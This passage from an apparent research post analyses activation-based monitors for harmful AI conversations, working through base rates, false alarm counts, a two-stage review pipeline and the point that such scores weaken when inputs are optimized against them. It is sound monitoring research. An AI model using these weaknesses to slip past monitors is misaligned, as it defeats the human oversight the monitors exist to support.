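But this works best when unusual behavior is common in the batch, as it was in these tests. Suppose the unusual inputs lie 4 standard deviations from the normal ones in some direction. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5 if they make up half of the batch, which is easy to detect, but only to 1.016 if they make up a thousandth of it.

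### How many alarms are real?

Rarity also limits how useful an alarm is when the detector scores each input separately. Suppose a monitor has 45% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, roughly the average result on MOOD, and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

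Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms are real, or about 4%. That is still far more than a reviewer would find in 1,044 conversations picked at random, which would contain only about one harmful case. The classifier without any OOD score would catch about 39 harmful conversations with the same number of false alarms. If all the harmful conversations involved insecure code, the version with the Mahalanobis score would catch about two.

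The false alarm rate of 1% applies only to familiar conversations. If 1% of the harmless conversations (999 of them) were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the monitor with the Mahalanobis score would flag about 983 of them, and total false alarms would roughly double to 1,972. If adding examples to the reference set worked as well as it did for Swahili, the total would fall to about 1,065.

*Functional Attribution* suggests running a fast activation-based monitor first and checking whatever it flags with a slower, more accurate method. At about 12 seconds per conversation, checking the 1,044 flagged conversations would take three and a half hours, while checking all 100,000 would take two weeks. Raising the first monitor's false alarm rate to 2% would catch about 56 harmful conversations instead of 45, but double the time for the second check. The slower method did very well on planted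 triggers, but nobody seems to have tested it on failures like those in MOOD. It also can't catch harmful conversations that the first monitor misses. Activation-based scores weaken when someone optimizes inputs against them, as Fort (2022) found for image classifiers in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*.
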